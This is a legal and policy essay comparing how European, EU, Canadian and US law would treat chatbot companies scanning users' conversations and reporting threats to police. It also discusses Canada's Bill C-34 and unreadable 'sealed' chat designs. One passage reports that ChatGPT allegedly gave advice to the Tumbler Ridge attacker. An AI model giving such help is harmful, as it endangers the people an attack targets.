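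### The European Convention on Human Rights

Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and correspondence. When someone complains of surveillance, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg asks:

1. Did the state interfere with the right?
2. Did it act under a law that is public, clear and contains protections against abuse?
3. Did it have a legitimate aim, such as public safety or preventing crime?
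4. Was the interference necessary in a democratic society, meaning that it met a pressing social need and was proportionate to its aim?

Governments seldom lose on the third question. Most surveillance cases turn on the second and fourth, which the court often considers together.

In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights examined the bulk interception that Snowden had revealed. It divided the process into stages: collecting messages, filtering them with search terms, having analysts read the results, and keeping or sharing what they found. The judges held that collecting a message interferes with privacy even if nobody reads it, and that the interference becomes more serious at each later stage.

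The court did not forbid bulk interception, but it found a violation because the British system lacked three safeguards. A government minister, instead of an independent body, authorised the interception. Warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms. Analysts could use search terms tied to a particular person without prior internal approval. A government could cite this ruling to defend chatbot scanning, since it suggests that careful supervision can justify searching many people without suspicion. However, the judges were writing mainly about foreign intelligence and messages that cross borders, not about a search of everyone's conversations for ordinary crimes.

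In *Podchasov v Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found Russia's rules on storing and decrypting messages disproportionate. Russian law required messaging services to store the contents of all users' messages for six months and to help the security services decrypt them. The authorities ordered Telegram to help them read the messages of six terrorism suspects, and Telegram replied that it could not do so without weakening encryption for everyone. The court held that the storage was itself an interference by the state, even though a private company carried it out, because the law required it. A country that ordered chatbot companies to abandon designs that prevent them from reading users' conversations, like the one Meta launched for its AI on WhatsApp, would face the same objection.

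The Convention protects potential victims too. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher obsessed with a pupil had wounded the boy and killed his father. The court held that the police must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life, though it found that the British police had not broken this duty. A credible referral could trigger the duty, but *Osman* did not require the police to search the whole population for risks they had no reason to know about.

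### European Union law

The EU has its own Charter of Fundamental Rights and its own court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Under the Charter, a limit on a right must be necessary and proportionate. It must also respect the essence of the right, and no benefit can justify a law that destroys that essence.

The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter about mass surveillance than the European Court of Human Rights. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that governments may not order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime. Governments may order this for a limited time when they face a serious, genuine threat to national security. The court allowed automated analysis of such data under similar conditions, but required a person to review any match before the authorities act against someone.

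Those rulings concern metadata, and content is more sensitive. In *Schrems* (2015), the court held that a law giving public authorities generalised access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy. A government could argue that a scanning law gives the police only the few conversations that companies report. That does limit what the police see, but the law would still make companies search all the other conversations on the state's behalf.

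EU legislation also separates a duty to search from a duty to act. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and other intermediaries, prohibits any general obligation on providers to monitor what they store or actively look for signs of illegal activity. Article 18 requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime may be past, present or likely, so Article 18 doesn't require the threat to be imminent and is broader than OpenAI's threshold.

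It is unsettled whether a chatbot is a hosting service under the Act. If it is, some referrals that are voluntary in the United States are mandatory in the EU. But Article 18, like Justice Mosk's rule for therapists, covers only what is already known, so it gives companies a reason not to look for threats.

### Canada

Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable search or seizure. Since *Hunter v Southam* (1984), Canadian courts have presumed a search by the state unreasonable unless someone independent authorised it beforehand. That person must normally find reasonable grounds to believe that the search will produce evidence of a crime.

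If a law fails under section 8, the government can still try to save it under section 1, which allows reasonable limits on rights in a free and democratic society. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the test in *R v Oakes* (1986). The government must prove that:

- the law has a pressing and substantial objective;
- the law is rationally connected to that objective;
- it impairs the right as little as reasonably possible;
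- its benefits are proportionate to its harmful effects.

In *Oakes*, police found David Oakes with a small quantity of hashish oil. The law at the time presumed that anyone who possessed a drug intended to sell it, unless he proved otherwise. The court struck down this presumption for lack of a rational connection, because having a small amount of a drug does not make someone likely to be a dealer. A law that treated every violent statement typed to a chatbot as evidence of a planned attack would depend on a similarly weak inference.

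Courts rarely uphold a search under section 1 of the Charter once it has failed under section 8, because the government would have to show that an unreasonable search was still a reasonable limit. In practice, courts do much of the weighing under section 8 itself. The Canadian government analyses one current proposal in its Charter Statement on Bill C-34.

### The United States

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and American courts apply it more through fixed rules than through an overall test of proportionality. They ask whether the government, or someone acting for it, conducted the search, and whether the search intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. If both answers are yes, officers generally need a warrant based on probable cause, unless an exception such as an emergency applies.

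For decades, the government could argue under the third-party doctrine that people give up their expectation of privacy in anything they hand to a company. The Supreme Court accepted this argument for bank records in 1976 and for dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Chatbot users hand every word to a company, so the doctrine could have left them without constitutional protection.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026 makes that much less likely. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone near the bank around the time of the crime. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, then the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that Chatrie had voluntarily shared his movements with Google and that two hours of data revealed too little to matter.

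Six of the nine justices concluded that the police had conducted a search. The majority wrote that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". It compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. It also rejected the idea that protection begins only once an intrusion reaches a certain extent.

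The case did not involve a chatbot, but a chatbot conversation is closer to an email or a private document than a location record is. The government's best remaining argument is that a ChatGPT user wants the software to use what he writes, whereas Chatrie did not want Google to see or use his movements in the ordinary sense. That distinction seems weak, since people who use Gmail also want Google's software to process their messages. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but preferred a test based on property, asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial".

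The justices preserved the exception that lets police search without a warrant in an emergency, and they sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. That question matters for what Christakis calls a reverse-prompt warrant, the chatbot version of a keyword warrant. The EFF argues that bulk orders of this kind often lack probable cause and don't describe precisely enough what the police may search. Justice Jackson noted in a separate opinion that officers in *Chatrie* at first wanted further data on all 19 users and narrowed their request only because Google insisted.

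### When a company searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. Under the private search rule, if a company searches on its own initiative and tells the police what it found, the police may examine the same material without a warrant. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look again at what the employees had already seen, because that revealed nothing new.

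*United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court decision that Gorsuch wrote before joining the Supreme Court, shows two limits to the rule. AOL's software had matched one image attached to Walter Ackerman's email with a known image of child abuse. AOL sent the email and its four attachments, without opening them, to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. An NCMEC analyst then opened all of them.

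The court held that NCMEC, though nominally private, was a governmental body or at least the government's agent, because federal law gave it special duties and powers to help the police. It also held that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's search by opening material that AOL had not examined. The courts later allowed the evidence against Ackerman anyway, finding that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

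Human review at OpenAI therefore also has legal consequences. If a reviewer reads a passage and sends it to the police, the private search rule probably allows officers to read that passage too. If the company sends a user's whole history, reading the parts no employee had opened may count as a new search. Sending only the relevant excerpts, as Cheon and colleagues recommend, would protect the user's privacy and the evidence. Appeals courts disagree about whether a software match alone is enough when no employee has looked at the file. A classifier's guess about a user's intentions would be a weaker basis for applying the rule than a match with a known image.

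A company can also become an agent of the state. Courts commonly ask whether the government knew about and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help the police or had its own reasons. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed but did not require railways to carry out, because the government had strongly encouraged them.

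This is a good reason for Congress to let companies decide whether to search, as it did for child abuse material. Appeals courts have held that a company does not become a government agent just because it must report such material.

### One scanning law in three legal systems

Suppose a legislature passes a permanent law requiring every chatbot company to scan all users' conversations for threats to life and to report each probable threat to the police. No judge approves the scan, and a company that refuses pays a large fine.

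Before the European Court of Human Rights, the government would have to concede that it had interfered with private life, because the court in *Podchasov* treated legally required storage as an act of the state, and the same reasoning covers scanning. Preventing murder is plainly a legitimate aim. The law would be most vulnerable on whether it was necessary and contained enough safeguards. The government could improve its chances by adding independent approval of what the software looks for, outside supervision and a remedy for users. It would still have to explain why a permanent search of everybody was proportionate when there is little evidence of how many attacks the search would stop.

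An EU country's law requiring general monitoring would probably fail before any judge weighed security against privacy, because the Digital Services Act, if it covers chatbots, bans such monitoring. The EU could pass a regulation that made an exception to the ban, but the regulation would still have to comply with the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court of Justice would then ask whether scanning all content destroyed the essence of the right to privacy and, if not, whether a narrower search would be enough.

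In Canada, the law would probably violate section 8 of the Charter because it authorises a search without individual suspicion or independent approval. Under section 1, the law's objective would pass easily. A court would probably also find a rational connection, since some attackers reveal their plans to chatbots and the government need not show that the law would catch them all. Minimal impairment would be the hardest step. The government would have to explain why it could not require companies to report only the threats they already find. That narrower requirement would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 without any new scanning.

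American courts would probably first find that the companies were acting for the government. *Chatrie* makes it likely that they would then find that the monitoring was a search, and the lack of a warrant would be the law's greatest weakness. The emergency exception would not help, because officers need facts pointing to a particular emergency and cannot search everyone in case one exists.

The government's best argument would be another exception, for "special needs" beyond ordinary law enforcement. The Supreme Court used it to uphold the railway drug tests, which were meant to prevent accidents. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the court refused to apply it to a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed the results to the police. The hospital ultimately aimed to get the women into treatment, but its immediate method was to collect evidence for the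 police. A law under which scan results go to the police looks much more like the hospital's policy than the railway tests. Limiting how prosecutors could use the reports would make it somewhat more like the railway tests.

If a defendant won this argument, the court might also exclude the conversation from his trial. A law meant to help find dangerous people could therefore make them harder to convict. The same evidence might have been admissible if the company had searched voluntarily.

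### What changes when the company scans by choice

| Legal system | Where compulsory scanning is most exposed | What limits voluntary scanning |
|---|---|---|
| European Convention | Necessity and safeguards | No direct limit on companies; the state must still protect privacy through its laws |
| EU law | The ban on general monitoring, then the Charter | Data protection law |
| Canada | Independent authorisation, then minimal impairment | The Charter restricts the police who receive a report, but not the company |
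| United States | The warrant requirement | Police may generally read without a warrant only what the company has already examined |

Most of these constitutional tests do not apply when a company scans conversations voluntarily, because constitutions mainly restrict governments. Users may find it hard to tell voluntary scanning from scanning required by law, since the same software may read their messages and the same police may visit them in either case.

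The EU goes furthest in applying a form of proportionality test to monitoring by private companies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, they need a lawful ground for processing personal data. If a company relies on its legitimate interests, it must show that the user's rights do not override them, though a regulator may apply this test long after the scanning has started. Companies also need a legal exception to scan private messages between people, as the dispute over the EU's temporary rules illustrates.

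Canada falls somewhere in between. In *R v Buhay* (2003), security guards at a bus station found marijuana in a rented locker and called the police. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the guards were not agents of the state, but that the officers still needed a warrant to take the drugs from the locker. In *R v Cole* (2012), it held that a school's right to inspect a teacher's work laptop did not give the police the same right when the school handed it over. A chatbot user could argue from these cases that he kept his privacy rights against the police even after OpenAI reported him. In a real emergency, officers could answer that they had no time to get a warrant.

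Government pressure makes it harder to tell voluntary scanning from compulsory scanning. Canadian courts ask whether a private party would have acted as it did without the state's involvement. When OpenAI's staff report a user under the company's own rules, the answer is probably yes. The answer is less clear when a referral results from a government request. In March 2026, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess a year of flagged messages. No order required the company to comply, but a user it had already decided not to report could fairly say that the government had prompted it to look again.

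## Rules proposed since the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which covers AI chatbots as well as social media. The bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to advise companies on when to call the police, and would make companies disclose how they decide. It would not order them to report users to the police.

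### What chatbot companies would have to do

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) covers chatbots that people can use to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship or therapy. General assistants like ChatGPT probably qualify, because the definition depends on how people could use the system, whatever its main purpose. The cabinet would set the minimum number of users, and could add smaller services that pose a significant risk. A company would have to:

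- reduce the risk that its chatbot gives users harmful content, including content that incites violence;
- reduce the risk that the chatbot behaves harmfully, for example by posing as a doctor or encouraging suicide or killing;
- make the chatbot break off immediately when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service where a human being is available at that moment;
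- publish guidelines that describe these measures, and give users a way to report failures.

The second duty would apply to the kind of advice ChatGPT allegedly gave the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The third, a crisis protocol, would do little harm when triggered by mistake. A novelist who triggered it by writing about a villain would see a helpline number and keep writing. A helpline worker can also ask the user questions, which OpenAI's reviewers can't. But the protocol could do harm if it interrupted a chatbot that was calming someone down, and it would do little about a user who ignored the helpline. In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI safety group, called the bill an important first step whose effectiveness depends on the details.

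To follow the bill's crisis protocol, a chatbot needs software that checks every conversation for stated intentions. This is compatible with section 12, which says that nothing in the bill requires a company to search proactively for harmful content, only because the bill defines "harmful content" narrowly. Content that incites violence, for instance, must be capable of causing someone to commit a dangerous act, and a plan typed privately to a chatbot probably isn't. Section 12 therefore protects chatbot users less than it appears to. Still, the crisis protocol requires only a scan by software that has to process the user's words anyway, and no person has to read them.

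Bill C-34 would require the chatbot to direct the user to a crisis service, but would not require the company to send the conversation there. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that these services could include the RCMP.

### When a company should call the police

Section 17 would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, what information they should provide and how. The guidelines would apply to content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The crisis protocol covers self-harm instead.

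This is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk". It doesn't mention imminence or an identifiable target, and in Canadian courts reasonable suspicion requires only a reasonable possibility based on facts. Almost any angry outburst that mentions a weapon might raise a suspicion of some risk. In the earlier invented example, a company that reported everyone its reviewers passed on, without investigating further, would send the police the names of about 10,000 people, fewer than 1% of whom would attack. The Commission could avoid this by choosing narrower circumstances within the broad category, but it would first have to consult the RCMP and the federal Privacy Commissioner.

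Companies would have no duty to follow the guidelines, because section 17 is not among the sections the bill says a chatbot company must obey in order to act responsibly. A company might still treat the guidelines as mandatory, since it would have trouble explaining to victims' families why it had ignored them before a killing.

Section 52 might let the Commission make police reports mandatory without a new vote in Parliament, because it would allow the Commission to require additional measures when a user expresses an intention to kill. The Commission would have to consult the Privacy Commissioner before issuing the police guidelines, but it would not have to do so before making regulations under section 52. A company could object that Parliament chose guidelines for contact with the police and did not intend the regulator to turn them into orders. The bill would be clearer if it explicitly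 ruled out such orders.

If the bill had been law in June 2025, OpenAI might still have decided not to tell the RCMP about Van Rootselaar, because the decision would have remained with the company. ChatGPT would have had to offer her a crisis service if she expressed an intention to hurt someone, and guidelines that did not require harm to be imminent would probably have favoured a referral.

The bill would not cover the Discord messages in which she allegedly discussed her preparations with James Bryant. Section 11 exempts private messages on social media from companies' duties, but not messages to chatbots, so the bill would cover the same messages if she had sent them to ChatGPT.

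### What companies would have to publish

Each company would submit a digital safety plan to the Commission and publish a version of it. The plan would include:

- the criteria and process, if any, that the company uses to decide whether to notify the police;
- the number of notifications;
- the name of each police agency notified;
- the circumstances of each notification.

The Commission would see all of this, but the public version would have to leave out the circumstances and anything else about a notification that could prejudice a criminal investigation. Companies could also omit confidential technical or commercial information. OpenAI might argue that this covers its unpublished criteria for assessing risk. If the Commission agreed, the public would learn little more about the threshold than it knows now.

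The requirement to publish the number of notifications would be a clear improvement. But a company would not have to reveal how many conversations its software flagged, how many its employees read, or what the police found, so outsiders still could not calculate its error rates.

Under the bill, only the Commission could carry out the kind of audit that the American privacy board made of the phone records programme. The Commission could order a company to give accredited researchers some of its data, but the bill excludes the content of chatbot conversations from the inventory they choose from and forbids the company from telling them the circumstances of any police notification.

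The bill adds one protection for conversations that reach the regulator. If the company has promised a user confidentiality, the Commission must generally keep the conversation secret, and courts generally cannot admit it as evidence unless the Commission discloses it in the public interest. Conversations that the company sends straight to the police do not have this protection. The bill also does not require a person to review a case before a referral, or the company to tell the user afterwards, though Cheon and colleagues recommend both.

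### What remains undecided

Much of the bill's effect depends on rules that don't exist yet. The Commission or the cabinet would still have to decide which chatbots are large enough to be covered, what extra crisis measures they need, and when companies must submit their plans. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, counts more than 30 powers for the Commission to make regulations. It puts the maximum fine for offences under the bill at the greater of $20 million and 5% of a company's worldwide revenue.

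In the October debate, one government MP defended leaving so much to regulation by saying that the alternative was a 1,500-page bill. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, found this claim implausible. Geist also quotes Jacob Mantle, a Conservative MP, who said the government expected the regulator to need 12 to 18 months or more before it could issue rules or guidance. If Parliament passed the bill in spring 2027, the police guidelines might not appear until 2028 or later.

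As of 5 December 2026, the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments pass. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) identifies a ban on social media accounts for under-16s as the main dispute, followed by the definition of hate speech. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, mentioned Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill to the committee. The attention to the ban could leave the police provisions, which the shooting did much to bring about, with too little scrutiny.

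### How the government defends the bill under the Charter

Canada's justice minister must publish a Charter Statement on every government bill, listing the rights the bill may affect and possible justifications for limiting them. The Department of Justice Canada's statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), tabled on 19 October, lists freedom of expression, liberty, protection against unreasonable search, the rights of people charged with offences, and equality. It accepts that a law authorising a search must appropriately balance privacy and the state's interest, and intrude no more than reasonably necessary. The government relies on section 1 of the Charter to justify limits on rights in general.

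The government concluded that the bill is consistent with the Charter, although it might affect freedom of expression (Karadeglija, 2026, *Social media ban for under-16s consistent with Charter, government says*). The department notes that freedom of expression does not protect threats of violence. That would help the government against a Charter challenge by a user who made a real threat, but not against one by a novelist whose fiction resembled a threat.

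Geist (2026), in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill*, calls the defence of the under-16 ban noticeably weak because it cites no evidence or case law and identifies less restrictive alternatives. The chatbot provisions are easier to defend on the last point because guidelines and disclosure are less restrictive than a duty to scan and report. A court would therefore have less reason to think Parliament had ignored a milder option.

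The government's previous online safety bill, the Online Harms Act, exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content. Geist's *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way* points out that the Department of Justice cited both limits as reasons why that bill complied with the Charter. Bill C-34 still does not require companies to search for harmful content, with the weakness described above, but its exemption for private messages does not cover chatbots.

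The main duty to protect social media users from harmful content has a clause saying that companies need not adopt measures that limit expression unreasonably or disproportionately, but the duties for chatbots do not. The Commission must consider expression and privacy when it writes rules and guidelines, but a chatbot company deciding how strictly to apply the law would not have the assurance that the clause gives social media companies. Adding the clause to the chatbot duties would be a simple amendment.

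### The argument in Canada

Two weeks after the shooting, Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy urged ministers to put chatbots under online safety law. They wrote that if a regulator had already existed in Canada, the government would have known OpenAI's thresholds without summoning its executives or reading about them in the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had justified its silence partly by saying that an unexpected police visit could harm a young person. Owen and Hayes called this concern "not entirely unreasonable", but they did not think a company should decide alone.

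They wanted the law to focus on risk assessments and safer design, with police reports as a last resort. Bill C-34 follows much of this plan.

Geist opposed extending the Online Harms Act to chatbots. That law was meant to stop harmful posts from reaching large audiences, and a chatbot conversation has no audience. He wanted separate legislation that would make companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. In *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026), Owen replied that companies already monitor conversations without regulation, and the public doesn't know on what terms.

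Both positions call for disclosure, and neither calls for compulsory reports. They differ mainly over how much else a regulator should control. Geist's concern is a reason to watch section 52, because a power to add crisis measures could bring back the duties that the government abandoned after its 2021 consultation.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it lacked a requirement for AI companies to report violent content to the police, which her province had asked for, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Miller told her that guidelines would set out the companies' responsibility. Such a requirement would have made OpenAI report the account in June 2025 if the account met the law's threshold. But "violent content" covers far more than messages from users who intend violence,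 so a law written in those terms would lead companies to send the police a great deal of fiction.

Emily Laidlaw, a law professor on the government's expert advisory group, supports including chatbots but told Osman that the government would have to define any reporting threshold "very narrowly". The threshold in section 17 is not narrow, so whether her condition is met will depend on the guidelines. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, doubted that legislation would help at all. She expects that a government that can demand personal information will keep finding good reasons to demand more.

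Civil liberties groups object to how much power the bill gives the regulator. Howard Sapers of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association said the bill's obligations were so broad that companies would be "tempted to over-comply", at the expense of users' expression and privacy. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, asked the committee to make the Commission more independent and to build protection for rights into the safety plans (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). One way to protect rights in the plans would be to make companies report mistaken referrals and complaints as well as the number of notifications. Without that information, the plans would rarely show that a company had reported too many people, though they could make it look negligent for reporting too few.

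The federal Privacy Commissioner could make recommendations on the police guidelines but could not veto them. If the Commission rejected a recommendation, it would have to tell him why. Osman cites a survey for the Commissioner's office in which 40% of Canadians thought businesses respected their privacy and 62% thought the government did. If those answers extend to chatbots, Canadians might trust a public body more than a company to set the threshold, but the survey did not ask about reports to the police.

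Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative MP, proposed a rival bill, the House of Commons of Canada's *Promotion of Safety in the Digital Age Act* (2025). It had its first reading in June 2025, the month OpenAI banned the attacker. According to Osman, the bill would cover AI platforms and have a judge, instead of a government body, decide whether anyone could have access to personal information. A judge's review would protect users well in most investigations, but in an emergency it would work only if a judge were available within hours or the law made an exception for urgent cases.

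### Other countries

Britain has concentrated on what chatbots produce. Its Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, MLex (2026) reports. The Act makes it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content, according to the law firm Wiggin. It also lets a minister make regulations to reduce the risk of harm to individuals. Ministers wanted that power because the existing Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it is a regulated service or part of one, as Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* sets out. The new offence gives companies a reason to control their chatbots' answers but not to report users.

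In the United States, California's Companion Chatbots Act took effect in January 2026. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, it requires safety protocols, age checks and crisis referrals for minors, and lets families sue. Texas has banned AI systems that encourage self-harm or violence. Neither measure, as the Centre describes it, involves the police, so companies in those states still decide for themselves whether to alert the police under the federal emergency rule. The right to sue could make California companies more cautious, because a family could argue that a proper protocol would have caught the danger.

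The EU may already have the strictest rule, if the reporting duty in its Digital Services Act turns out to cover chatbots.

### Conversations that the company cannot read

All these laws assume that the company can read what its users write. Meta's WhatsApp mode of May 2026, with its sealed hardware, takes the opposite approach. Systems of this kind generally work as follows:

1. The user's phone asks the sealed part of a server's processor for a signed report identifying the software that is running there.
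2. The phone checks the report, then encrypts the message so that only that software can decrypt it.
3. The AI reads the message and writes a reply inside the sealed area.
4. The reply leaves in encrypted form, and the phone decrypts it.

The AI still has to read the words, but the employees who run the server see only encrypted data. Users have to trust the hardware maker, and someone independent needs to check that the approved software does what the company claims.

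In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis describes the WhatsApp mode as the first mass-market example of confidentiality enforced by design rather than by promise. Such a design also guards against lawsuits and data breaches, so it would have done more than any referral threshold to protect the people whose ChatGPT conversations a court ordered OpenAI to produce.

The design also prevents employees from noticing an attacker. If Van Rootselaar had used a sealed chatbot, no employee would have read or debated her descriptions of gun violence. A company could still respond to a complaint from someone who had seen the conversation on the user's phone, but few attackers would show it to anyone.

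A chatbot whose conversations the company cannot read can still refuse to help with an attack, or end the conversation and offer a crisis line, without telling the company. The crisis protocol in Bill C-34 could therefore work even if the company cannot read conversations. The Commission would find it harder to check how well the protocol worked, though, because the company could test the software only on invented conversations.

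A company could also program the sealed software to send an alert when it detected a threat. Conversations would then stay private unless the software flagged them, which is how Apple's proposed phone scanner would have worked. The alert would need to include part of the conversation for a reviewer to judge it, and a government could press the company to scan for other subjects. The company could no longer truthfully promise users that it couldn't read their conversations.

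If one service scans conversations and another can't read them, a careful attacker can choose the second, as can an abused woman planning her escape. Scanning would then mainly catch people who acted on impulse or didn't know they had a choice.

### How the options differ

An independent screening body would review companies' reports before they reached the police. NCMEC does something similar for child abuse reports, and Germany's federal police sort those reports before local officers act. Such a body could employ people trained in threat assessment, and it would not share a company's fear of lawsuits or its interest in hiding what its chatbot said. It could also compare reports from several companies about the same person. Under Canada's Bill C-34, companies would notify the police directly and the Digital Safety Commission would learn of it later, so the Commission would not do this screening.

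| Option | Who is read | Who decides on a police report | Which error it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary referral | Software scans everyone; staff read flagged users | The company | Either, depending on whether the company fears blame for silence or for intrusion |
| Published thresholds | The same users | The company, by criteria that outsiders can examine | Either, depending on the threshold |
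| Mandatory reporting | Software scans everyone; staff may read more users to avoid fines | The legislature sets the rule and the company applies it | False positives |
| Independent screening body | The same users, and the body's staff also read what companies send | The body | Fewer false positives, but delays could cause false negatives |
| Unreadable chats | Nobody | Nobody at the company | False negatives |

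A company could combine some of these options by publishing its threshold, sending borderline cases to a screening body, and reporting directly to the police any user who says he is on his way to kill someone. The screening body would need staff at all hours to avoid delays like the one in the Korean case. If the government ran the body or gave it special powers, courts might treat it as part of the state, as an American court treated NCMEC, and limit what it could open without a warrant.

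Mandatory reporting is harder to combine with chats that companies cannot read, because a company could avoid the duty to report by making its chats unreadable. A legislature could prevent this only by requiring companies to keep chats readable, which would expose all users to the leaks, lawsuits and government demands that unreadable chats prevent.
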